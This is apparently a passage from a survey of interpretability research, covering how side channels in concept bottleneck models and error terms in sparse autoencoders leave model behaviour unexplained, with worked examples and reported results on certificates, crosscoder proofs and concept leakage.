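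The guarantee is weaker for longer outputs. Suppose a language model and its explained-only version agree on 95% of individual tokens in the full model's own text. If disagreements were independent, about 36% of 20-token texts (0.95²⁰) would match throughout. In the worst case, every 20-token text could contain one disagreement (20 × 5% = 100%), so 95% agreement per token doesn't guarantee that any text of that length matches throughout.

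If people can recognise bad answers, they can test the full model on the same inputs, which usually gives a tighter limit. The bound is more useful when bad answers are hard to recognise but someone can show, by reading the explained part, that it does not produce them. Counting disagreements requires no judgement about which answers are bad.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs

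s is an average over inputs from one source. Suppose a hospital takes 5% of its X-rays with a portable scanner, and a model's side channel changes the answer on all of those scans and no other images. Then s is 0.95 at that hospital. In a clinic that uses only portable scanners, s would be 0, and the bound would allow bad answers for every patient.

We can say something about a new source if we know how much it differs from the old one. If no input is more than k times as common as before, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of k:

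new disagreement rate ≤ k · (1 − s)

Portable scans are 20 times as common in the clinic as in the hospital, and 20 × 5% = 100%. If the new source contains inputs that the old one never produced, no finite k works, so the old test gives no limit.

A user who wants harmful output can search for unusual prompts, so the inputs no longer come from the source used for testing. Good agreement on ordinary text would not guarantee any limit on what the model does with prompts like the scrambled malware request described earlier.

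### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a formal upper limit on a language model's average loss, a guarantee they call a certificate. To calculate it, they replace the original model's activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how well this version predicts the next token.

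They measure the loss in bits, using −log₂ p instead of −ln p, so the loss rises by one bit each time the probability of the correct token halves. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so they average the model's prediction equally with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of width Δ ≈ 17.

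The certificate starts from a simple inequality. The original model's loss can't exceed the SAE version's loss plus the absolute difference between them. Two more terms cover features that the researchers have not seen before and the uncertainty of measuring on a sample:

original loss ≤ loss through the SAE + average difference + Δ · η + sampling margin

To calculate η, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal collect every feature that is active somewhere in a calibration text of 2.24 million tokens, then restrict the SAE to this pool. η is the share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool. The formula assumes the largest possible difference, Δ, for each of these inputs.

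For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 test sequences of 32 tokens each, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss through the SAE | 6.206 |
| Average difference from the original | 0.915 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.049 |
| Sampling margin for 95% confidence | 0.748 |
| Certificate | 7.92 |

Testing the original model directly on the same number of sequences gives a much tighter limit of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept a looser limit because a direct test would provide no information about the SAE. They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

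This is an easy standard to meet. The SAE version is usually worse than the original, so its loss is roughly the original loss plus the difference, and the formula adds the difference again. At layer 30, this gives 5.29 + 2 × 0.915 ≈ 7.12 bits before the two smaller terms. By the same calculation, an SAE could raise the loss by up to 5.8 bits and still meet it with a large enough sample. An increase of that size typically means the correct token is more than 50 times less likely.

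Results for other layers show how much a certificate can leave open. The lowest possible certificate in the table assumes an unlimited number of test sequences.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Same top token as the original | Loss through the SAE | Lowest possible certificate | Non-vacuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 bits | 26.3 bits | Never |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 bits | 17.0 bits | Never |
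| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 bits | 12.5 bits | Yes |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.9 bits | 10.7 bits | Yes |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 bits | 7.2 bits | Yes |

Layer 20 passes, although replacing its activations changes the top token 64% of the time. The 1 − s bound would therefore allow bad tokens that often, even if the SAE version never produced any. Using the layer 20 SAE lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 44.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage.

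These figures may make the Llama SAEs look worse than they are. The SAEs normally keep 192 features active, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 so that all three models in the study had the same number. A stricter version of the certificate has to hold for every possible feature pool of the same size at once. At layer 30, this version needed about 5,000 sequences with 64 active features, but only about 1,000 with 128.

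The certificates were also non-vacuous for the other two models, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B. The stricter version used about 2,000 sequences for GPT-2 Small and about 3,000 for Gemma-2B. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary certificate changed little from layer to layer, so the advantage of late layers in Llama-3-8B is not a general rule.

To find out why Llama's early layers did so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original with the SAE version after different numbers of further layers. At layers 4 and 8, the two already differed noticeably at the start, and the difference grew sharply within one or two layers. From layer 24 on, the initial difference was small and hardly grew.

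The penalty for missing features can be far larger than their effect. In one test at layer 30, removing every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text left the loss through the SAE at 6.21 bits but raised the certificate to 22.9 bits. About 89% of inputs used at least one removed feature, and the formula gave each of those inputs the maximum penalty. A vacuous certificate therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has lost important information.

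The theorem assumes that test sequences are independent and come from the same source as future inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested damaged text, keeping the feature pool from clean English web pages. New certificates were still non-vacuous for all three models after they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but were vacuous when the tokens were completely random. The certificate from clean text did not cover the damaged text, so the researchers had to measure the terms again for each kind of text.

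The certificate also concerns average loss, which rare behaviour barely affects. If a model gives the correct token a probability 1,000 times too low on one token in a thousand, its average loss rises by only about 0.01 bits. Because the formula doesn't use the features' names, a dictionary of unreadable features would get the same certificate if its reconstructions had the same effects.

### Compact proofs for crosscoders

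A compact proof guarantees that a model performs well on a given set of inputs, and takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. Understanding how a model works should make it possible to prove more about it with less computation. Researchers had previously written such proofs by hand for very small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder could in principle supply such a proof automatically.

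A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary with one list of features shared by many layers. For each input, it produces one set of feature strengths, u, and a separate decoder for each layer uses u to reconstruct that layer's activation. The proof compares the true activation with the reconstruction at every layer, starting from the input.

The error at each layer has two sources. An error from the previous layer can grow as it passes through the network, and the new layer may turn the previous reconstruction into something other than its own reconstruction. The proof adds the largest possible contribution from each:

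error at layer ℓ ≤ K · (error at layer ℓ − 1) + transition error

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the first error is 0.1, and K is 2 and the transition error 0.05 at every layer, the limit grows to 0.25, 0.55, 1.15 and 2.35 over the first four layers, and to almost 20,000 after 17. The real error may be far smaller, because the limit is calculated as if every error pointed in the direction the layer stretches most.

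The proof then splits the transition error into one part that measures how well each feature's effect can be predicted on its own and another that measures what happens when several features act together. In MLP layers, the paper handles the second part by choosing the feature that contributes most to each neuron on each input. It calculates the neuron's output from that feature alone and counts all other contributions as possible error.

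Suppose three features contribute 3, −2 and 0.5 to a neuron that outputs its total input when positive and zero otherwise. The neuron outputs 1.5, but the dominant feature alone would give 3, so the true error is 1.5. The proof counts it as |−2| + |0.5| = 2.5, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. The paper calls this amount a measure of interaction, but it can be above zero even when features simply add up. If two features contribute 3 and 1, the neuron outputs 4, and the proof still counts an error of 1.

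An attribution graph has no such penalty, because it adds the contributions of all features before applying the threshold. The compact proof is stricter because it must hold without recomputing how every combination of features behaves.

In experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The proof would therefore count the other 70% as possible error. Penalising these other contributions while training the crosscoder raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction loss.

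They also tested how much performance the dominant features could recover alone, by removing all other features at each neuron in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features kept 63% of what the full set recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the performance that the full set recovered. Making a crosscoder easier to use in a proof can therefore mean that it captures less of the model's behaviour.

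The paper reports meaningful limits for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model, where the accumulated error is too large to guarantee anything. Its proof doesn't yet cover normalisation, and its analysis of attention is incomplete. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate avoids these difficulties by running the real later layers and measuring the loss. Because it relies on measurement, its guarantee holds only for inputs from the source they tested.

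## What information do the remainders hold?

A side channel that changes many answers may carry information that no concept covers, or it may carry a second copy of the concepts. Adding a concept would address missing information but not a copy, which lets the model bypass an existing concept through an unlabelled route. SIS can be low in either case. Error terms may contain information that a larger dictionary would turn into named features, or something that a sparse dictionary can't represent.

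### Missing information, copies and combinations

The difference is easy to calculate for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, because the categories form 20 groups of five. The flowers group, for example, includes roses and tulips. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) used the 20 groups as concepts. A model given only the correct group can only pick at random among its five categories, so it is right 20% of the time.

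If all categories are equally common, naming one takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. The group provides log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, and the choice within the group provides the other log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. A side channel could hold either of these:

- Only the 2.32 missing bits, for example "the third category in its group". The model then needs both the concept and the side channel.
- All 6.64 bits, for example "tulip". This includes a copy of the group, so the model can ignore its concepts.

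A side channel can also hold combinations of concepts that the answer formula can't form, as in the XOR model described earlier. These combinations add no information, but removing them would lower accuracy unless the formula also changed.

*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) calls the side channel the "residual" and uses "concept-residual overlap" for concept information that the side channel repeats. A measure of shared information would also count the XOR model's combinations as overlap, even though that model needs them.

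### Swapping concepts between images

The 2023 paper tests for overlap in three ways. The researchers replace a model's predicted concepts with the true ones, replace them with those predicted for another, randomly chosen image, or randomise the side channel. If the model depends on its concepts, using another image's concepts should make its answers much worse. If the list of concepts is complete and the side channel contains no copy of them, randomising the side channel should barely worsen the answers.

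They ran these tests on CIFAR-100, on 36,369 knee X-rays, and on the bird photographs with both majority-vote labels and the original annotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. "Standard" is a side-channel model with nothing to limit overlap, and "low-overlap" is one whose training penalises information shared between the concepts and the side channel.

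| Data | Model | Normal use | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Strict bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | Standard | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Low-overlap | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| Birds, majority vote | Strict bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | Standard | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Low-overlap | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Birds, original labels | Strict bottleneck | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
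| | Standard | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| | Low-overlap | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| Knee X-rays | Strict bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | Standard | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Low-overlap | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

On CIFAR-100, the standard model's accuracy dropped by only one percentage point when it received another image's group, but fell to 2% with a random side channel. The side channel must therefore have identified the category with almost no help from the concepts.

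The majority-vote birds are a clearer case of copying, because the full list of concepts already determines the species. The standard model still got 75% right when given another image's concepts. A need to combine concepts can't explain this, because the strict bottleneck reached 99% from true concepts with the same kind of one-layer answer network.

Relying on the side channel is more justified with the original bird annotations. Supplying these annotations to the strict bottleneck lowered its accuracy from 47% to 37%, close to the best result Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the same annotations. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that side-channel models learned to ignore concepts that were too noisy to help.

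Correcting the concepts is not enough to detect a copy. Replacing the predicted groups with the true ones raised the standard CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 60% to 72%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on its concepts. The swapping test gave a different result, possibly because true labels are more extreme than predicted scores and so affect the answer more.

### Training against overlap

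The low-overlap models reduce the mutual information I(C; Z), which is zero only if the concepts C and the side channel Z are independent. During training, a helper network learns to predict the side channel from the concepts, and a penalty discourages side channels that the network can predict.

Reducing only the correlation between the side channel and the concepts would be easier, but the side channel could still contain a copy of a concept. Suppose a side-channel unit is 0 for every patient without bone spurs and either −1 or +1, equally often, for patients with them. Its average is 0 in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with the spur concept. But its absolute value is 1 exactly when there are spurs, so a neural network could recover the concept perfectly.

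Zabounidis and colleagues also tried iterative normalisation, which removes correlations between units. On the bird dataset with majority-vote concept labels, models trained with either this method or the mutual-information method reached 96% accuracy when given the true concepts. When given another image's concepts, the normalised model still reached 60%, compared with 19% for the mutual-information model.

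The mutual-information penalty worked best on the X-rays. Using a random side channel lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%, while using another patient's concepts lowered it to 40%, about the same as for the strict bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 11% with a random side channel, the same as the strict bottleneck.

Some overlap probably remained on CIFAR-100. Another image's group is correct by chance about 1 time in 20, and the model is 83% accurate when it has the correct group. Without overlap, accuracy in the swapping test should therefore be about 0.05 × 83% ≈ 4%, but it was 8%.

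The size of the side channel also matters. After the concepts were corrected, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of models with standard training peaked at about two side-channel units and then declined, while the mutual-information models kept improving as the side channel grew. A few units can hold the choice among five categories, and extra units can also hold a copy of the group.

In the 2023 results, the penalty lowered normal accuracy relative to standard side-channel models by three percentage points on both versions of the bird task and by five on the X-rays. Zabounidis and colleagues later named this class of models Disentangled Concept-Residual Models (D-CRMs). They report significant overlap in standard models across five datasets, including CelebA, and say mutual-information training restored reliance on the concepts without sacrificing predictive performance.

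Independence can also be too strict a goal. Suppose a model that classifies animals has the concept "lays eggs" but lacks "scales". Most animals with scales lay eggs, so a side channel that records scales also carries information about whether the animal lays eggs. The penalty would discourage the side channel from recording scales, even though the model needs that information to recognise reptiles.

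For side channels of 8 to 32 units on CIFAR-100, mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy with true concepts, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. On the majority-vote birds, neither measure was consistently the better diagnostic.

### Can leakage be useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga treats a side channel as one form of leakage and argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. Most earlier work aims to reduce leakage. For example, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure it and guidelines for avoiding it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a component that predicts a concept may also encode other information.

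Critics of leakage make three main objections. Correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects if its value also carries other information. A person who reads only the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. And hidden information may let the model use shortcuts that fail when the inputs change, such as relying on a hospital's scanner type instead of the patient's condition.

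Espinosa Zarlenga responds by defining "benign leakage". He divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a leftover part Rᵢ. R stands for all the leftover parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that R contains all the information in the input about the answer that the concepts don't contain. Localisation means that C̄ᵢ provides as much information about the answer as the true concept would, even when we already know Rᵢ and the representations of all other concepts (Ĉ₋ᵢ).

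We can check both conditions on CIFAR-100 by treating the group as a single concept. A side channel with only the 2.32 missing bits satisfies both. A side channel with all 6.64 bits satisfies sufficiency because it includes the missing bits, but it fails localisation because it already identifies the category, so the group adds 0 bits instead of 4.32. The definition therefore allows a side channel to carry the information missing from the concepts, but not a full copy of the concepts.

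He adds a training loss that penalises wrong answers when every concept has its true value. He expects this to encourage localisation too, because reading a concept from the place where an intervention sets it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. He doesn't optimise localisation directly, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

One of his experiments supports this idea. He chose 22 neurons in an ordinary bird classifier and set them to the true values of 22 concepts during training, without training them to predict those concepts. The network became responsive to corrections, and the neurons also learned to recognise their concepts to some extent. On average, a neuron ranked a photograph with its concept above one without it 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

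He also examined the model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, which was far more accurate than a strict bottleneck. For each bird species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.01 matched.

This is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts similarly, but it doesn't rule out a copy among the 500 units, because many small weights can add up. The gain in accuracy from corrections doesn't rule one out either. The standard models of Zabounidis and colleagues also received true concepts during training, and corrections raised their accuracy on the majority-vote birds from 79% to 93%, yet they barely depended on the concepts. Giving the 500-unit model another image's concepts would be a more direct test.

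Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but says they apply to neural networks in general, and he doesn't try to rebut them. His case is strongest for a user who wants accurate answers that respond to corrections. An auditor who needs to know everything an answer depends on has more reason to object, because sufficiency requires the unlabelled part to contain all the relevant information that the concepts lack.

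### Predicting an SAE's error from the activation

An SAE's error has no concept labels to compare it with, so researchers have to study its contents in other ways. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well a linear function of the original activation can predict the error.

The earlier layer output (4, 3, 1) shows why this could reveal missing features. If the dictionary has no feature for the third number, that number always ends up in the error. A linear formula that copies it from the activation then predicts that part of the error perfectly.

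Other errors don't follow a linear formula. Suppose an SAE sets any feature strength below 1 to zero and keeps all others. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.9 then leave errors of 0.5 and 0.9, but a strength of 3 leaves none. The error rises with the feature's strength and then drops to zero at 1, so no straight line fits it.

Engels and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using public collections of SAEs for each. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They used 150,000 of these to fit a matrix b* that minimises the difference between b*x and the error, where x is the activation, and tested it on the rest.

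The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. If the formula were merely correcting reconstructions that were too short, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

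### Dividing the error into three parts

Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE error that b*x predicts the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. They compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active features per token. In the middle layers, the total error fell as the SAEs grew but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, so the larger SAEs reduced only the linear error.

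The total error also seemed to level off above the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues use these trends to divide the error into three parts. For example, a dictionary might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, with a linear formula predicting half of that error and the trend suggesting that even a very large dictionary would leave 22% unexplained.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Share of variance |
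|---|---|---|
| Absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn | 30% − 22% | 8% |
| Linear error that remains at any size | 22% − 15% | 7% |
| Nonlinear error | half of 30% | 15% |

These figures are invented, but in one real SAE with about 16,000 features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the linear and nonlinear errors were also about equal in size.

Separating absent features from lasting linear error requires extrapolating the trend to dictionaries that nobody has trained. Nonlinear error may not always stay flat. In some other layers, it declined somewhat as dictionaries grew, although Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be sure. In the middle layers, it also fell when the SAEs could use more active features per token.

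A small SAE's error on a token was a good predictor of a larger SAE's error on the same token, so a researcher can estimate where a larger SAE will have high error before training it.

### Does the nonlinear error contain anything?

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and "dense" signals, which would take many features to represent. They suspect that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes in estimating the features it has learned. If so, much of the nonlinear error would reflect the dictionary rather than the language model.

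To test their method, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations, so they knew the true features, and then added noise. Their estimate of dense signals correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to these activations, and their estimate of SAE mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the activations' reconstructions. The method didn't work as expected when they built the activations from random directions instead, so the interpretation depends on real features resembling the ones SAEs find.

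They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. If the linear error contains more unlearned features, an SAE should reconstruct it more easily and learn clearer features from it. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the predicted direction but too small to show that the two parts have entirely different contents.

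One method kept the learned directions fixed and searched for better feature strengths for each activation. It lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poorly chosen feature strengths therefore can't account for much of the nonlinear error, although badly learned directions still could.

The nonlinear error matters for predicting the model's output, whatever its origin. Engels and colleagues restored the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more for its size.

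### Training a dictionary on one subject

A dictionary may lack a feature because that feature is rare in the training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features included ones for only about 60% of the boroughs.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 exam questions and similar examples. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the public SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and they recovered more of the models' performance. They had features for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and taste, while many of the public SAEs' features responded to common words such as "often" or "get".

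The linear formula also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error. This fits the idea that a dictionary trained on a narrower subject can learn features that a general one leaves out. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the remaining error is smaller but more purely nonlinear.

A higher nonlinear share of the error doesn't necessarily mean more nonlinear error. Suppose a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained (18 points linear and 12 nonlinear), while a medical SAE leaves 14% (3 points linear and 11 nonlinear). The nonlinear share of the error would be 40% for the general SAE and 79% for the medical one, even though the medical SAE has slightly less nonlinear error.

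The reported results leave some doubt about whether this happened. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, but they also report a higher measure of nonlinear error relative to the activation's variance. If both values were measured on the same text, the increase would mean that the nonlinear error grew. Their evidence that the total error shrank is clearer.

The improvement also applies to medical text. The SAE trained on averaged conversation turns did very badly on single tokens, and a medical dictionary could similarly leave more unexplained in legal documents or computer code.

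### What do error terms contribute to verb agreement?

A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied error terms in a subject-verb agreement task. The team gave Gemma-2 2B sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". They used public SAEs and a version of the method of Marks and colleagues, who had found important error nodes in this kind of circuit.

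The researchers first found a problem with the average faithfulness score. The denominator of each prompt's score is the full model's preference for the correct verb minus the averaged model's, and this difference can be tiny. If the preference is 0.3 for the full model, 0.2 for the averaged model and 1.2 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (1.2 − 0.2) / (0.3 − 0.2) = 10. A few such prompts can distort the average.

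They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model strongly preferred the correct verb. This lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the kept prompts and failed almost completely on the other half, so few individual prompts had a faithfulness close to even the corrected average.

On the filtered prompts, the team replaced the residual stream's error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 important features at layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and faithfulness rose to roughly 0.75–0.85. Much of the error terms' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through features that the SAEs had already learned.

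This doesn't tell us what the error terms themselves contain. If a feature at layer 18 represents a plural subject, restoring it gives the model the information it needs, whatever earlier layers used to compute it. The team and a commenter on its results discuss several explanations:

- The errors may contain features that the SAEs failed to learn. The team found this surprising for such a common task, because about 12 SAEs in a row would have had to miss them.
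- Several layers may build up the "plural subject" feature together. SAEs for single layers might not represent the intermediate steps, which would then appear in the errors. This was the team's original hypothesis, but restoring a single feature was not enough to recover performance, as they had hoped.
- Removing the errors may give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Those layers could then fail to compute the right features even if the errors contained nothing about the subject.

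When the researchers replaced an error term with its value from a sentence with the opposite subject, the model's preference shifted towards the other verb form. The error terms must therefore contain some information that differs between the sentences, which counts against the last explanation as a complete account. All the explanations could still be partly true.

The commenter suggested restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error alone brought back performance, the errors might mainly keep activations within their normal range. If the linear error alone did, the errors would more likely contain features that the SAEs had missed.

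The team describes its results as preliminary and partial. It also tried to train crosscoders to find features spread across several layers, but many of the crosscoders' features never became active. Removing parts of a model can be misleading too, because other parts sometimes compensate.

### What could more concepts or larger dictionaries remove?

Adding concepts can reduce a model's need for a side channel. In Marcou and colleagues' animal experiment, the strict bottleneck with all 85 concepts almost matched the ordinary network, so a side channel would have had little missing information to supply.

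A model can keep relying on a side channel it no longer needs. The majority-vote bird data had a complete list of concepts, but the standard model still depended mainly on its side channel. Adding more concepts would have given the side channel more information to copy. Removing the copied information required a change in training, which is possible because concept models can be retrained along with their explanations.

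| Content of the remainder | What could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Information missing from the concepts | More concepts, if the model can predict them well |
| Copies of the concepts | Training that penalises overlap |
| Combinations of concepts | A more flexible answer formula |
| Features absent from the dictionary | A larger dictionary, or one trained on a narrower subject |
| Linear error that remains at any size | A different kind of dictionary |
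| Nonlinear error | More active features per token, or a different kind of dictionary |

In principle, a complete list of concepts would leave no information missing. But for SAEs with a fixed number of active features, the trends Engels and colleagues found suggest that some error would remain no matter how large the dictionary.

Engels and colleagues also suggest adding a small "dense side channel" to SAEs for signals that sparse features can't represent well. This would lower the reconstruction error, but part of what is now in the error term would move into another component that has no named features.

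## What goes unexplained without appearing in either remainder?

An explanation can be wrong even if a concept model has no side channel or a dictionary leaves no error term. A concept's score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, and researchers can give a dictionary feature a name that describes it badly. Some calculations, such as those that determine a language model's attention pattern, belong to neither the named part nor the remainder.

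### A concept score can contain the answer

Suppose a model has to distinguish 20 equally common bird species, ten of which have black wings. Its only concept is "black wings", which it scores between 0 and 1. The model learns to encode the species in the second decimal of this score.

| Species | Black wings? | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.91 | 1 |
| Raven | yes | 0.92 | 1 |
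| Cardinal | no | 0.03 | 0 |
| Blue jay | no | 0.04 | 0 |

Every rounded score is correct, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. But there is leakage even without a side channel, because the unrounded score identifies a single species, whereas wing colour alone would leave ten possibilities.

Even a linear formula can identify the species from the code. If s is the concept score and mₖ is the code of species k, the formula can give that species the score mₖ·s − mₖ²/2. Subtracting s²/2 from every species' score turns each into −(s − mₖ)²/2 without changing their order, so the species whose code is closest to s scores highest. To someone reading the formula, the model would appear to recognise 20 species by whether their wings are black, with no indication of how.

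Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage in trained models. A learned concept can carry more information than the true concept does about the answer (concepts-task leakage) or about another concept (interconcept leakage). For example, a score for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) might also carry information about its stage (how far the cancer has spread). Doctors define the two independently, so a score that mixes them could mislead someone who reads it as the grade.

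Concept accuracy can miss information that a predicted concept carries about other concepts or about the answer. In one small example, Parisini and colleagues compared a model that passes on concepts only as yes-or-no values with one that passes them on as probabilities. The two had essentially the same concept accuracy, but the probabilities also varied with the other concept and the answer.

Concept embedding models have even more room for leakage, because they represent each concept with a whole vector. Parisini and colleagues report substantial leakage in these models under all the settings they tried. Debot and Marra count the vectors as a side channel. If an auditor counts them as concepts instead, the measured remainder shrinks even though the model hasn't changed.

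### Measuring what a score adds to its name

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the information that predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y when the true concepts c are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. In the bird example, the true wing colour leaves ten equally likely species, so H(y|c) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The score's second decimal removes all of that uncertainty, so the second term is 0 and the leakage is 3.32 bits.

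Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to estimate the two terms. One predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the other uses both the true and predicted concepts. Each classifier's average −log p for the correct answer estimates the remaining uncertainty, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated leakage.

They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features could leak into the concept scores. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they allowed less leakage. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. This can happen because the second classifier has more inputs to learn from and may do worse than the first when data are scarce.

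The measure also cannot detect leakage when the list of concepts is complete. On the majority-vote bird labels, the true concepts already determine the species, so H(y|c) is 0 and the measured leakage must be 0, even if a model takes every answer from the second decimal of one score, such as wing colour. Parisini and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares each learned concept with the corresponding true one, and the learned wing score would contain far more information about the species than true wing colour does.

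Leakage can also mean that a decision rests on irrelevant concepts, as it would if a model recognised a kitchen partly through a concept such as "feathers". *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) introduces a metric for this, the Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). But wing colour is relevant to bird species, so the model with the hidden code could pass a check for irrelevant concepts. ICC and the information measure therefore address different faults, even though both papers use the word "leakage".

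### Why standard training allows leakage

Training a concept bottleneck model rewards each score for predicting its concept, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this doesn't restrict what else the score contains. In the worst case, a concept's component could encode the entire input and still meet the training goal. Extra information often improves the answer, so training favors keeping it.

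The paper proposes a minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds a penalty for information beyond the concept. For a concept component Z, its concept C and the input X, the goal is:

I(Z; X | C) = 0

Once the concept is known, the component should reveal nothing more about the image. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the component towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would obscure any information encoded in the second decimal place.

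One of the paper's tests used MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects on a robot arm. The models had to name the object's shape using concepts that give little information about shape. The researchers left the object's horizontal position out of the concepts and measured what fraction of the uncertainty about that position was removed by the concept components. They did the same for omitted attributes of birds.

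| Model | MPI3D: uncertainty removed | MPI3D: correct shapes | Birds: uncertainty removed | Birds: correct species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

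All the concept models predicted the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy, and the standard model's answers were almost perfect. The strong penalty reduced the standard model's answer accuracy by 75 percentage points, so most of its correct answers must have depended on information in the concept values beyond the concepts they are named after. Its original accuracy would make it look fully explained, since it has no side channel. Two existing models that restrict what passes from the concepts to the answer reached only 24.2% accuracy, which makes it unlikely that the added noise caused the drop.

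These MPI3D concepts were deliberately incomplete, and the effect was much smaller on the bird data. There, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and still left some of the omitted information in place.

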